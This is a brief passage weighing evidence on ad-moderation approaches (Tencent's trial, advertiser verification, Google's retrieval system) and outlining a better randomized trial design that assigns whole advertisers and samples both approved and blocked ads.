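Tencent's trial is the best evidence that a platform can make better decisions about individual ads, because experts checked for both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected ads under live conditions. The evidence on advertiser verification is stronger on the effects of applying a rule to a whole market, but much weaker on the burden on honest advertisers. The case for Google's retrieval system rests on a description of its benefits without figures.

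A better trial would assign whole advertisers, along with any linked accounts, to the old or the new system. When a platform assigns ads one at a time, an advertiser blocked by the new system can resubmit the ad and may get the old one. The trial would also have to run long enough for advertisers to respond. It would have to cover every country where they operate, or the new system would seem to have stopped ads that had only moved to another country. Experts could then judge a random sample of each group's running ads against the intended policy. To count wrongful blocks, they would also need to check a sample of blocked ads, including those whose advertisers did not appeal.
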